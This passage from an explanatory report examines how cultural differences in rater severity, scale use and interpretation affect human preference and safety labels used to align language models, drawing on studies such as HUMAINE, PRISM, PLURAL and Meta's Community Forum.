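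But the models' severity varied from question to question. In 30 of the 90 combinations of model and question, the model was significantly more or less severe than its overall severity predicted. All nine models applied the general label "hate speech" more readily than expected, but they were mostly less likely than expected to label a comment as dehumanising or as calling for violence or genocide. They seem to have applied the criteria for severe hate more literally than people did. A developer who replaces an international group of raters with one of these models therefore also adopts its severity and its interpretation of the criteria. The comments were largely in English, so the results don't show whether a model's severity changes with the language.

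The models' thresholds for those three severe criteria were also out of order. In a working scale, each step up should require a more hateful comment than the step before. Yet the models agreed well with one another about violence, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.76, which shows that raters can agree on a label even when the scale doesn't work.

### Why raters must share items

In a nested design, even the Rasch model can't separate harsh raters from bad answers. If Brazilians score one set of answers and Germans another, we can add any number $c$ to the quality of every answer in the German set and to the severity of every German rater without changing the predictions:

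$$(\theta_n + c) - \delta_i - (\alpha_j + c) - \tau_k = \theta_n - \delta_i - \alpha_j - \tau_k$$

In principle, one answer scored by both groups is enough to link their scores, because its quality is the same for both. If X scores P at 90 and a shared answer R at 70, while Y scores Q at 65 and R at 45, then P and Q both score 20 points above R. Y scored R 25 points lower than X did, so adjusting for Y's severity removes the 25-point gap between P and Q.

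With only one shared answer, the comparison would depend heavily on chance. Kennedy and colleagues had each person label six comments from a common reference set and 20 others. Each of the other comments went to four people, in overlapping batches that connected all the raters in one network. Every rater also saw comments ranging from supportive to genocidal.

The overlap helps only if the raters are judging the same quality. If Brazilians scored a factual answer 80 and a comforting one 65, and Germans did the reverse, both groups would average 72.5 and appear equally severe, even though they disagreed about what makes an answer good. The statistical model would fit these scores badly, which should alert the developer that adjusting for severity can't make them comparable.

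An opinion that applies equally to every answer is harder to detect. If all the answers use an informal tone that Germans dislike, that dislike will appear in the model's estimates as German severity. The developer could add formal answers to the shared set and check whether the gap narrows. If Germans also rate those answers 15 points lower than Brazilians do, tone isn't the explanation, but some other general dislike still could be.

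### Anchoring vignettes

Another way to learn how people use a scale is to have them rate fixed descriptions, called anchoring vignettes. If two people give the same description different scores, researchers attribute the difference to how they use the scale and adjust those people's other scores to account for it. This requires two assumptions. The first, response consistency, is that each person uses the scale the same way for the vignettes as for the real question. The second, vignette equivalence, is that everyone understands the vignettes alike.

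*Effects of anchoring vignettes on comparability and predictive validity of student self-reports* (He, Buchholz and Klieme, 2017) tested the method on data from 296,415 students in 64 cultures who took part in the 2012 round of PISA, an international study of 15-year-olds. Before rating their own teachers' support, the students rated three imaginary teachers. One set homework every other day and always returned it before exams, another set it weekly and always returned it before exams, and the third set it weekly and never returned it before exams.

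The simplest adjustment replaces a student's rating with its position among the vignettes. If $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the student's ratings of a worse and a better imaginary teacher, and $y$ is the rating of the real one, the new score is

$$C = \begin{cases} 1 & y < z_1 \\ 2 & y = z_1 \\ 3 & z_1 < y < z_2 \\ 4 & y = z_2 \\ 5 & y > z_2 \end{cases}$$

Before the adjustment, Albania, Kazakhstan, Jordan, Singapore and Indonesia had the highest scores for teacher support. After adjustment with two vignettes, the top five were Shanghai, Hong Kong, Macao, Singapore and Taiwan, a change that He and colleagues see as a correction for modest answers in Asia. The adjusted scores also did better in tests of measurement invariance when the researchers treated them as ordered categories. The link between teacher support and mathematics results changed from −0.02 to 0.10. Theory predicts a positive link, but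 both values are small.

The vignettes worked better in some countries than in others. The share of students who ranked the three teachers inconsistently ranged from 11% in Russia to 63% in Albania, and these students tended to have lower mathematics scores. The imaginary teachers differed only in how they handled homework, a topic the questions about real teachers hardly covered. Vignettes are helpful but "not a cure-all", according to He and colleagues.

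*Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior amongst adults* tested both assumptions by comparing older people's ratings of their mobility and thinking with objective measurements in eight African and Asian countries. Both assumptions failed between countries, though people within some countries did seem to understand the vignettes in the same way. Where the assumptions fail, adjusting ratings with vignettes can introduce a new bias.

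Vignettes can also be used only as a test, without adjusting anything. Lin and Lee (2023), in *Anchoring Vignettes as a Diagnostic Tool for Cross-National (in)Comparability of Survey Measures*, asked about 2,000 people in each of nine European countries to place three imaginary parties on an eleven-point scale from left to right. They set aside differences between individuals and calculated how much of the remaining variation depended on country:

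$$R = \frac{\text{country} + \text{country-by-party}}{\text{party} + \text{country} + \text{country-by-party}}$$

Each term is a variance. The result was 0.112, so most of the variation came from real differences between the parties. The same calculation gave 0.903 for an older study of whether people in China and Mexico felt they had a say in politics. Hungary and Poland differed from the other seven countries, which suggests that comparisons between eastern and western Europe need more care.

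These results are encouraging for developers, but Lin and Lee described each party's position on the same four policy areas, so they had told people what "left" and "right" should mean before testing how they used the numbers. The measure also depends on the choice of vignettes, because more extreme parties would increase the party variance and lower $R$ even if the countries differed just as much.

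### A vignette for model answers

For helpfulness, raters in Brazil and Germany could score three short cases about a user called Ana, who asks a chatbot how to connect a new printer:

1. The answer describes a different printer. Ana gives up.
2. The answer leaves out a step. Ana works it out in half an hour.
3. The answer is correct and easy to follow. Ana is printing five minutes later.

The cases describe what happened to Ana instead of showing the answers, so translation can't easily change their tone. People are also less likely to disagree because of their values about a printer problem than about unemployment or family advice.

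Suppose a Brazilian scores the cases 30, 60 and 90, and a German scores them 20, 45 and 70. If the Brazilian then gives the unemployment answer 80 and the German gives it 65, both place it between the second and third cases, so the 15-point gap is weak evidence that their opinions differ. If the German had instead scored the cases 30, 60 and 90 too, harsher scoring probably wouldn't explain the gap.

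Someone who takes "helpful" to mean comforting may give all three cases about the same score, since none of them offers comfort. Such ties would be a sign that the vignettes and the real answers don't measure the same thing for everyone. Raters might also be more generous towards an imaginary chatbot than towards the real one, which would violate response consistency. The developer would need separate cases for respectfulness or offensiveness, which adds work. He and colleagues advise caution about using one set of vignettes for several constructs.

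### What choices remove

Pairwise choices avoid much of this work. A description of HUMAINE on the Hugging Face website, which presents a large project for comparing language models, states that choosing between two models is more reliable than scoring each from 1 to 5. For scale use, the advantage is a matter of logic. Let $u_P$ and $u_Q$ be a rater's opinions of two answers, and let $f$ be the rater's way of turning opinions into scores. As long as $f$ always rises with the opinion,

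$$u_P > u_Q \quad \text{means} \quad f(u_P) > f(u_Q)$$

A harsh rater, a generous rater and one who prefers extremes all choose P. The developer doesn't need to know $f$.

Raters can still apply different criteria when they make pairwise choices. One who looks for comfort and one who looks for information can choose opposite answers to the same question. Choices also discard the same information as standardising. X's strong preference for P counts as much as Y's weak preference for Q, and a German who finds both answers terrible still has to pick one.

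Random choices can also look like a difference between countries. Suppose careful raters in both countries would choose P over Q 73% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of about 1 between the rewards in the Bradley–Terry formula. If half the raters in one country click at random, P's share there falls to

$$0.5 \times 0.73 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.615$$

or 61.5%, and the estimated gap falls to about 0.47. The country seems to care half as much about the difference, although its careful raters have exactly the same preferences.

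If raters can declare a tie, they also need a standard for when two answers are close enough. HUMAINE uses an extension of the Bradley–Terry formula with a term for ties:

$$p_A = \frac{e^{\eta}}{Z}, \quad p_{\text{tie}} = \frac{\nu}{Z}, \quad p_B = \frac{e^{-\eta}}{Z}, \quad Z = e^{\eta} + e^{-\eta} + \nu$$

Here $\eta$ is the advantage of A over B, and $\nu$ is how readily people call a tie. The table shows two countries with the same advantage for A ($\eta = 0.5$) but different values of $\nu$.

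| | Few ties ($\nu = 0.25$) | Many ties ($\nu = 2.25$) |
|---|---|---|
| A wins | 66% | 37% |
| Tie | 10% | 50% |
| B wins | 24% | 13% |
| A's share, counting a tie as half a win | 71% | 62% |
| A's share, ignoring ties | 73% | 73% |

Counting each tie as half a win makes raters in the second country look less convinced that A is better. Ignoring ties gives the correct answer here, but only because the formula assumes that calling ties more readily reduces the votes for A and B by the same proportion.

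### American and British choices in HUMAINE

In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) present the results of HUMAINE, for which they recruited 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom to compare 28 models. Each person chose a topic, sent the same messages to two unnamed models, and then picked a winner or declared a tie on each of four qualities and overall.

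People called a tie in only 10% of overall comparisons but in 65% of those about "Trust, Ethics & Safety". The models may have been equally trustworthy, or the conversations may have given people little evidence to judge by. A person who asked for a recipe has hardly any basis for comparing two models' ethics. A tie doesn't show which of these happened, or whether the person thought both models were good or both were bad.

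Age affected models' ranks more than ethnicity or politics did. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.3 for ethnicity and 1.5 for politics. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among British people of that age. Among those over 55, it ranked fifth in the United States and tenth in the United Kingdom. Differences in how people use rating scales can't explain such shifts, but differences in topic might, because people chose their own topics, as they did in PRISM.

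Older people also called more ties. On task performance and reasoning, the share of ties rose from 32% in the youngest group to 39% in the oldest. Petrova and colleagues' model uses the same value of $\nu$ for all groups on each quality. If older people are simply more willing to call a tie, the model may underestimate how strongly they prefer one chatbot to another.

The study is less informative about differences between countries. Its statistical model includes age, ethnicity and politics but has no separate term for country. Since supporters of Labour and the Democrats live in different countries, a general difference between British and American users could appear as a political one. The four qualities also came from a pilot study of 514 people who represented only the American population, so nobody had tested whether British people group the qualities the same way.

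Petrova and colleagues found that in the United States, age and politics had mostly separate effects on how often people called a tie, whereas in the United Kingdom the effect of age depended more on politics. They suggest that the British party system may explain this. But some of the British groups were tiny, such as Black supporters of Reform UK, who contributed only 26 observations. If the true tie rate were 10%, chance alone would typically move the observed rate in a group of that size by about six percentage points. Each demographic group also had its own schedule of comparisons, which favoured pairs of models that seemed evenly matched, so some groups may have called more ties because they saw more closely matched models.

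Choices can still provide evidence of differences between countries. In a blind test in *PLURAL* (2026), the estimated probability that people preferred the project's model to an ordinary one was 0.72 in India, 0.71 in Japan and 0.58 in Brazil. If Brazilians shared the Indian preference, nearly two-thirds of their choices would have to be random to produce 0.58, so random clicking alone is unlikely to explain the gap. Sampling error may explain part of it, though, and the Brazilian figure wasn't significantly above 0.5.

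If two groups favour opposite answers, that is stronger evidence of a difference between them than if their majorities differ only in size. Random clicks and extra ties pull a result towards an even split, but in a large sample they shouldn't turn a preference for A into one for B. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) measures the probability that two groups favour opposite models in a pair, and reports substantial disagreement between groups on the comparison website LMArena. If Brazilians and Germans reliably chose opposite answers to the same question, harsh scoring could not explain it, but a different understanding of "helpful" could.

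## Ratings of principles

People can rate principles as well as answers. A developer that trains a model on written principles might ask people in several countries how strongly they agree that "the model should respect local customs". Unlike people rating an answer, who can read the text itself, these raters have to imagine the situations the principle would apply to. High scores in every country may therefore not justify using the principle everywhere, because people can agree with the same sentence while imagining different situations.

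### Agreeing on customs, disagreeing on an answer

Suppose people rate this principle by thinking of some customs, judging how good it would be for a model to respect each one, and averaging. If the customs are either manners (greetings, dress, food) or family roles, group $g$ gives the principle a score of

$$S_g = w_g M_g + (1 - w_g) F_g$$

where $M_g$ is how good the group thinks it is to respect manners, $F_g$ is the same for family roles, and $w_g$ is the share of imagined cases that involve manners.

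| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of imagined cases about manners | 90% | 50% |
| Respecting manners | 95 | 95 |
| Respecting family roles | 45 | 85 |
| Score for the principle | 90 | 90 |

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot for help applying for a full-time job. In her town, mothers of small children usually stay at home. The chatbot drafts the application but advises her to get her family's agreement first, because people there expect it. Group B will tend to like this answer and Group A will tend to find it intrusive, although both groups rated the principle 90.

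Conversely, two groups can judge every case alike but give a principle different scores. If Group B also valued respect for family roles at 45, its score for the principle would be 70, and the developer would see a 20-point gap in support between the groups.

There is some evidence that people in different countries think of different things when asked about "culture". For *Cultural Perspectives and Expectations for Generative AI* (van Liemt, Shelby and colleagues, 2026), a team at Google surveyed 5,629 people in 13 countries about what they understood by the word. Europeans tended to mention music, literature and history; Asians mentioned ancestors and the nation; and people in sub-Saharan Africa described a "total way of life". When participants picked the three aspects of identity that mattered most to them when thinking about culture, 48% of Americans included family, compared with 18%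 of Japanese people and Indonesians.

"Culture" and "customs" are different words, and the samples differed in age. All the Nigerian participants were under 35, but fewer than 40% of the Italians were. Still, *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) describes a consultation with the same pattern. People in several countries agreed that AI should be accessible, but in education, Nigerian participants took this to mean good output, while Japanese and German participants took it to mean personalisation.

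### Importance ratings in PRISM

Before talking to any model, PRISM's participants rated statements such as "It is important that an AI language model produces factual and informative responses" on a slider from "Strongly disagree" (0) to "Strongly agree" (100). Kirk and colleagues report averages of 86 to 89 for factuality, fluency and helpfulness, with standard deviations of 14 to 16. The average for reflecting the participant's own values was only 54, with a standard deviation of 26. Those scores roughly formed a bell curve around the middle, so participants weren't split into two opposing groups.

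Participants give up nothing by agreeing that facts matter, which may be why the scores are so high. Scores this high are a poor basis for comparing countries because the slider stops at 100. Suppose that without this limit, people in one country would average 95 and people in another 110, with individuals typically varying by 20 points in either direction. If the scores follow a bell curve, recording everyone above 100 as 100 lowers the averages to about 89 and 96, so the 15-point gap shrinks to 7. A 7-point gap could also arise just because people in one country are more reluctant to use the top of the scale.

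Scores near the top of the scale can show that hardly anyone in any country rejects a principle. If one country averaged 60 for factuality while the others averaged 88, the gap would need explaining. But a ranking of countries that all average between 85 and 90 means very little.

After each conversation, participants rated how well their favourite model had done on the same qualities, and how much each quality had mattered in choosing it. The two sets of ratings correlated strongly with each other, except for safety, but only weakly with the importance ratings from the survey. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the conversations, the models or the design of the task may explain the weak correlation with the survey. For example, someone who cares a lot about facts may still choose an answer for its tone if all four answers are correct.

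The ceiling also weakens correlations. Suppose a participant's importance rating would vary by 10 points from one day to the next for no reason. With a standard deviation of 15, the share of the variance that reflects lasting differences between people is

$$\frac{15^2 - 10^2}{15^2} \approx 0.56$$

Even a perfect relationship with a perfectly measured quality would then produce a correlation of only about 0.75, the square root of 0.56. With a standard deviation of 26, the share would be 0.85 and the highest possible correlation about 0.92. So the weak correlations don't prove that people were wrong about what they value, but they do mean that a developer can't use importance ratings to predict which answers people will like.

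### What people write without a list

PRISM's participants also described in their own words how an AI should behave. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale sorted all 1,500 descriptions by the values they mention. Truthfulness was the most common, but only 49% of participants asked for it. When participants rated the importance of factuality, the average was close to the top of the scale. People readily rate a good quality as important when they see it on a list, even if they wouldn't have thought of it themselves.

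Most people who asked for truth just used words like "factual" or "accurate". Of those who said more, some wanted to hear all sides and make up their own minds, some wanted the consensus of experts, and others wanted the truth even if it was unpopular. If a user asks whether a herbal remedy works, an answer that gives only the medical consensus would satisfy someone who wants expert consensus, but might look like censorship to someone who wants the truth even if it is unpopular.

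Some participants also attached conditions that a single importance score cannot capture, for instance that an AI should never sound human "unless otherwise asked". The percentages are approximate because two people who sorted the same sample of descriptions agreed only moderately (a kappa, or agreement score, of 0.49 out of 1).

Another way to avoid the ceiling effect is to make people choose between principles. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (Carroll, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports a choice experiment on 11 ethical principles with 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia. Overall, people put most weight on privacy, fairness and transparency, and little on sustainability and solidarity. Their priorities varied by country and by whether the AI was for medicine, finance or education. But the largest group, 47% of participants, showed no particular preference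 for any principle except responsibility. They may not care about the others, or they may not have known what a word like "solidarity" would change about an AI system, since they still had to imagine the cases themselves.

### Public consultations

Several organisations have asked people in different countries how AI should behave. The table compares three of these exercises, as described in OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) and in the Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index*.

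| | OpenAI, 2025 | Meta forum, October 2023 | Global Dialogues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | About 1,000 | 1,545 | Over 6,000 in seven rounds |
| Countries | 19, with about a third of participants in the US | Brazil, Germany, Spain, US | 70 |
| Languages | English for reading; participants could explain their choices in their own language | Portuguese, German, Spanish, English | Not stated |
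| Task | Rank four answers to each prompt | Rate proposals before and after a weekend of discussion | Discuss and answer questions online |
| Test of how people understood the terms | None described | A quiz about chatbots, not about the proposals' wording | None described |

Meta's forum, which it ran with Stanford University, came closest to a rating of principles. In all four countries, about two-thirds or more of participants agreed after the discussions that chatbots should be "predictable and inoffensive by default". In Brazil, 73.3% of participants agreed with this, and 49.7% agreed that any chatbot should be able to say things some people find offensive, as long as users are informed. The two shares add to 123%, so at least 23% must have agreed with both. Those answers can be consistent, because a default can have exceptions, but responses to the first proposal alone wouldn't have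 shown which exceptions participants accept.

The forum also asked whether chatbots should draw on the perspectives of organisations in the user's area. One version of this proposal set a limit based on human rights, and another explicitly ruled out such a limit. The table shows how many people agreed after the discussions.

| Draw on local organisations' perspectives | Brazil | Germany | Spain | US |
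|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regardless of their human rights records or treatment of marginalised groups | 45.9% | 27.1% | 29.2% | 40.5% |
| Unless the perspectives conflict with human rights or marginalise some groups | 56.7% | 68.0% | 64.2% | 63.3% |

Brazilians supported the idea more than Germans by 19 points without the limit, but Germans supported it more by 11 points with the limit. If the forum had only asked whether chatbots should reflect local perspectives, the result would have depended on which limit people assumed. A difference in how the translated limit sounded could explain the reversal, but a general habit of agreeing with proposals can't.

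Some opinions also changed over the course of the discussions. In Spain, the share of people who wanted chatbots to be humanlike rose from 37.7%, the smallest of the countries surveyed, to 53.7%, the largest, so the ranking of countries depended on when people were asked.

The forum's quiz included a question on what it means when a chatbot hallucinates, but it did not test whether people understood "offensive" or "local organisations" in the same way. Participants read arguments for and against each proposal, which probably helped them imagine cases, but each country held its discussions separately and in its own language. Chang and colleagues advise treating the forum as four independent deliberations. Meta has since held forums about AI agents, one in India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa in 2024 and one in India and the United States in 2025.

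OpenAI had participants rank answers to 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects instead of rating principles. A language model then ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for how its models should behave. People agreed with this model about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

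Participants weren't asked to review the Model Spec, so the 80% agreement doesn't measure their support for it. OpenAI acknowledges that the rules leave a lot open. For example, different readers could apply the rule that the model "should generally fulfill requests from any point on the opinion spectrum" in different ways. The ranking model had also learned from data on human preferences, so it might have agreed with people fairly often without any rules. Having it rank the answers again without the Model Spec would show how much the rules contributed. OpenAI's announcement also gives no figures by country, so the overall agreement could hide large national differences.

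According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Global Dialogues* page, participants join through Prolific for sessions of 15 to 60 minutes. Most of the published results concern how people use AI and whether they trust it, but a few concern how it should behave. For example, 54% found AI companions acceptable for lonely people, and 73% wanted to actively discourage children from becoming attached to AI.

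One of the sharpest cultural divides was on a question that asked whether people had ever felt that an AI truly understood their emotions or seemed conscious, to which 36% said yes. Agnew, the project's research director, reports that people in Arabic-speaking regions rejected AI consciousness while Southern Europeans were open to it. But an AI can seem to understand someone's feelings without seeming conscious, so people in different regions may have been answering different parts of the question.

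Each round has about 1,000 participants from 50 to 70 countries, or around 17 per country. If half of a country's population agreed with a statement, the share in a random sample of 17 would typically be off by 12 percentage points. *The Global Representativeness Index* (2026) compares the samples with the world's population on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The samples score about 0.83 by continent, but only 0.34 by country, gender and age combined. The project may be able to compare large regions, but not most countries.

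*Surveys Considered Harmful?* (2024) criticises the assumption that surveys like these capture the cultural context of their questions. Researchers can check this assumption with a small number of cognitive interviews. Gallup interviewed 48 people this way in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom before finalising a set of survey questions about AI.

### From a values survey to training data

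*PLURAL*, published in July 2026, uses language models to turn general opinions into particular cases. It starts from the Integrated Values Survey, which combines the World Values Survey and the European Values Study and covers 156,658 people in 92 countries. The researchers kept 41 groups of questions about how people ought to behave or what is worth pursuing, and sampled 100 people from each of 20 countries. For each person and group of questions, they gave a language model the person's answers and demographic details, and it generated five requests for advice, each with one answer the person would supposedly prefer and one they would reject. The researchers put the total at roughly 500,000 examples, although 2,000 people, 41 groups and five requests make only 410,000.

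In one example, a factory worker asks whether to join an unofficial strike over safety after two accidents in a month, and the preferred answer is to stay out of it. The survey respondent had presumably told an interviewer that they wouldn't join unofficial strikes, but they might have made an exception for a dangerous factory. The language model wrote the scenario, and the respondent never saw it. The researchers checked 50 examples and judged 98% of them faithful to the survey answers. This shows that the examples followed the direction of the answers, but it doesn't show that the respondents would have chosen the same advice.

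Any problem with comparing the survey's answers between countries also affects the examples. The survey uses nationally representative samples and trained interviewers, but neither guarantees measurement invariance. Lomazzi and colleagues tested questions about solidarity from the 2017 European Values Study, one of the two surveys that *PLURAL* draws on, and found that they lacked scalar invariance. Other questions may have it, but researchers would have to test them.

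The conversion could even magnify such problems, because the instructions told the language model to take sides rather than sound neutral. Suppose two people are equally torn about whether divorce is justifiable, but one tends to choose slightly higher numbers. On a scale from 1 to 10, that person says 6 and the other says 5. The language model may then write opposite preferred answers for them, which turns a small difference in how they use the scale into a disagreement about divorce.

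The researchers showed that most of the differences between countries remain after converting the survey answers into synthetic examples. A simple program identified which of five countries a person came from with 89% accuracy using the original answers and 78% using the synthetic examples, compared with 20% for guessing. But the program can make these identifications from differences in translation or scale use just as well as from differences in values.

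The researchers tested the data with 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan. Each person compared two models' answers to ten dilemmas, such as whether to compete with colleagues for a promotion. One model had been trained on examples from that person's country. The chance that people picked its answer was 66% against the same model without this training, but 57% against a model trained on Community Alignment, which was not significantly above 50%. The dilemmas came from a set of 36 on which the two models' automated scores differed most, so the models may be harder to tell apart in ordinary use.

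These evaluators chose the answer more typical of values in their country, which isn't necessarily the one they preferred. One Japanese evaluator wrote that Japanese society emphasises harmony but that they personally cared more about individual expression. The researchers also asked which answer matched the evaluators' own values, but they report only the results for typicality. Asking people what is typical encourages stereotypes, and the evaluators weren't representative of their countries. In India, 53 of the 68 were men and 52 were under 30. The result is evidence that the training moved the model towards these evaluators' image of their country, but much weaker evidence that people there would want such a model.

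### Room for local application

One could argue that it is useful that people read "respect local customs" differently. A rule that settled every case would get little support across countries, but each country can apply a general rule in its own way. Somewhat similarly, many national constitutions promise equality, and each country's courts decide what that requires.

But courts are local, and people can usually appeal against their decisions. When a developer trains a model on a general principle, one feedback model may apply it for every country. Where the principle is vague, the feedback model interprets it, rather than people in Nigeria or Japan. OpenAI found that rankings based on its own rules can change depending on which model interprets the rules.

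Shared principles are therefore more useful if people from each country also judge specific cases. A developer could ask everyone to rate "respect local customs", describe the first example that came to mind, and then judge the same few answers, including the one about the mother's job application. If the countries differ only over greetings or forms of address, the model can follow each country's judgements under the same principle.

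This is harder to defend for family roles. The woman who wants a job lives in the town too, and most of her neighbours may prefer an answer that she doesn't want. The proposals in Meta's forum show that people disagree about whether local views should prevail in such cases. Even with high scores for the general principle, the developer still has to decide which limits apply.

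## Pooling labels from several cultures

Suppose raters compare a long answer with a short one, and 80% of raters in country A prefer the long answer, compared with 30% in country B. If a developer recruits 70 raters from A and 30 from B, the long answer wins by 65 votes to 35. With 30 raters from A and 70 from B, it loses by 45 to 55. A reward model learns to favour length here if trained on the first set of labels and to avoid it if trained on the second, even though preferences within each country are the same.

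If $w$ is the share of raters who come from A, the long answer's share of the votes is

$$0.8w + 0.3(1 - w)$$

The share of all raters who prefer the long answer passes 50% when A supplies more than 40% of them. The pooled label therefore records the majority choice among the people the developer happened to recruit. It describes the model's users only if each country makes up the same share of users as of raters. It also doesn't show why the countries differ. People in B may like brevity, or translation may have made the long answer tedious.

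Votes also leave out how strongly people feel. According to *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026), recovering an average preference from such varied raters requires knowing how strong each preference is, and the paper proposes estimating this from how long people take to choose. Response times could mislead across languages, because people reading in a second language probably take longer whatever they think of the answers.

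### How recruitment changes who is satisfied

Kirk and colleagues used data from PRISM's American and British participants to simulate the effect of recruitment. They repeatedly drew a small group of people, used the group's average ratings to pick one of the 21 models, and calculated how well that model suited the wider population. Smaller groups picked a poor model more often. Groups drawn from only one part of the population tended to pick models that suited everyone else less well.

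An average can hide a loss for some groups. In the simulation, models picked by groups of 100 white Americans did better for the American population as a whole than models picked by representative groups of 100, but they left non-white participants worse off. No model pleased a majority. People in the American sample rated even the most popular one highest only 45% of the time when it appeared with three others. The simulation compares groups within each country, so it doesn't measure the effect of changing the mix of countries.

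### Cultural zones in eight safety datasets

The broadest evidence on countries comes from safety ratings. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026) searched 1,062 candidate records for datasets that recorded both the raters' demographics and where they came from, and found only eight. These include PRISM and D3CODE, a collection of offensiveness ratings from 21 countries.

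The researchers placed each rater in a cultural zone on the map that Inglehart and Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. Zones group countries by shared values and by historical, economic or religious background rather than by location, so the Philippines belongs to the "Latin America" zone. The researchers then fitted a multilevel model, which estimates differences between groups together with the variation among individual raters and items:

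$$H_{ij} = \beta_0 + \beta_C C_i + \beta_D D_i + u_i + v_j + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $H_{ij}$ is rater $i$'s harm rating of item $j$, and $\beta_0$ is a baseline. $C_i$ is the rater's cultural zone, and $D_i$ is the rater's age, gender and, where the dataset recorded it, ethnicity. The other two $\beta$ terms measure how far each group's ratings tend to run above or below the baseline. The term $u_i$ is the rater's own tendency, $v_j$ is the item's general harmfulness, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is everything else. For yes-or-no ratings, the researchers used a logistic version.

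Adding the zones to a model that already contained demographics significantly improved its predictions in six of the eight datasets. The unexplained variance among raters fell by 4.6% on average. A large part of that average comes from CulturalFrames, where people judged machine-made images for stereotypes and the variance fell by 18.5%. Raters from each culture judged their own set of images, so differences between the images may explain this large drop. The average drop for the other seven datasets is about 2.7%.

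The fall in PRISM was 1.1%, a small effect that is hard to interpret. It disappeared when Saakyan and colleagues replaced the zones with countries' scores on the map's two dimensions, traditional to secular-rational and survival to self-expression, so those values don't seem to explain the differences between zones. Another plausible explanation is that participants talked about different things, since they were rating the safety of their own conversations.

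A significant zone effect means that raters from different places gave different ratings after allowing for demographics, but the regression can't identify the cause. In the chatbot dataset DICES-990, for example, all raters lived in the United States or India. The zone term reflects everything that distinguishes the two groups, including how the researchers recruited them and how readily they call something unsafe. The individual term $u_i$ doesn't separate these causes, because it measures how far a rater departs from others in the same zone. A habit that the whole zone shares is included in $\beta_C$, along with any difference in values. Saakyan and colleagues therefore claim more than the regression shows when they call their results evidence for the importance of "geo-cultural values".

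### Items that only one group finds unsafe

A developer also needs to know which labels would change. Saakyan and colleagues call an item culturally sensitive if people from exactly one part of the values map would judge it unsafe. They divide the map into four quadrants, according to whether a country leans traditional or secular and towards survival or self-expression, and proceed as follows:

1. For each item and quadrant, count the ratings and how many of them say "unsafe". In D3CODE and in DIVE, a set of machine-made images, any rating above the lowest point of the scale counts as unsafe.
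2. Leave out a quadrant if it has fewer than three ratings, or if all its raters share one gender or age group. In some datasets the same rule applies to ethnicity.
3. Estimate the probability $H$ that most people in the quadrant would call the item unsafe. The calculation starts by treating every share from 0% to 100% as equally likely, then updates on the votes.
4. For each quadrant $q$, calculate the probability that it alone would call the item unsafe:

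$$S_q = H_q \prod_{r \neq q} (1 - H_r)$$

If $S_q$ is above 0.5, the item is culturally sensitive.

In one D3CODE comment, the commenter calls something disgusting and asks how many more decades the Roman Catholic Church will need to "wise up". All five raters from traditional, self-expression countries marked it as offensive, and none of the eight from secular, self-expression countries did. $H$ is 0.98 for the first group and 0.002 for the second, so $S$ is about 0.98.

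The table gives the share of culturally sensitive items in the six datasets where raters from different quadrants judged the same items. The stricter threshold is $S > 0.7$.

| Dataset | What people rated | Culturally sensitive | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIVE | Machine-made images | 13.9% | 5.6% |
| DICES-990 | Chatbot conversations | 13.1% | 7.5% |
| D3CODE | Social media comments | 10.9% | 3.4% |
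| CREHate | Possible hate speech | 11.1% | 2.6% |
| NLPositionality | Possible hate speech | 11.1% (1 of 9 items) | 0% |
| Severity | Types of harmful content | 3.0% (2 of 66 items) | 1.5% |

Saakyan and colleagues conclude that a developer who leaves out some cultures could miss roughly 10% of unsafe items. But the percentages in the table are shares of all comparable items, so they don't measure the proportion of unsafe items that a narrower group of raters would miss. The definition also counts an item as unsafe if any one quadrant rates it unsafe. This is a choice about how cautious to be, and the researchers warn that always siding with the most worried group could lead to excessive refusals or censorship.

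### What chance and scale use can produce

The rule can classify an item as culturally sensitive on little evidence. If two of three raters in one quadrant say "unsafe" and none of three in another does, $S$ is 0.69 × 0.94, or about 0.64, which is enough. If each of the three raters in both quadrants had a 50% chance of calling an item unsafe, 22% of such items would still count as culturally sensitive. Adding raters wouldn't reduce this share when opinion is evenly split. With four quadrants the share would be only about 1%, because three of them must lean towards "safe" at once, but many items have valid ratings from just two or three quadrants.

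A simple check is to shuffle the raters between quadrants at random and count the sensitive items again. If the shuffled data gave a rate of 8%, chance would explain most of an observed 10%. Saakyan and colleagues report results for several thresholds but no such comparison. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of hate-speech labels with three annotators per post, acknowledges that its data can't distinguish a real difference in where people draw the line from one person misreading the post. The Severity dataset had about 742 raters per item, far more than the others, and the lowest rate of sensitive items. This is consistent with small samples inflating the other rates, but 66 types of content are too few to settle it.

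Differences in how people use the scale could have a similar effect. Suppose everyone finds a D3CODE comment very slightly objectionable. On the scale from 0 to 4, five raters in one quadrant give it 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, and five in another give it 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0. A 1 counts as an "unsafe" vote, so the first group has one such vote and the second has four. $S$ is then 0.79, which passes even the stricter threshold. A reluctance to use the bottom of the scale would be enough to produce this difference. D3CODE's check with harmless test messages gives some protection, but people may use the scale differently for comments that are less clearly harmless.

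In DICES-990 and CREHate, people answered yes or no, and the rates were about as high, so the rule about ratings above zero can't be the whole explanation. But people who answer yes or no also have to decide how bad something must be before they call it unsafe. The traditional, survival-oriented quadrant was the only one to object in 60% of the sensitive items in D3CODE, 69% in DIVE and 82% in DICES-990. This pattern is consistent with a general readiness to say "unsafe", whether from real concern or from habit.

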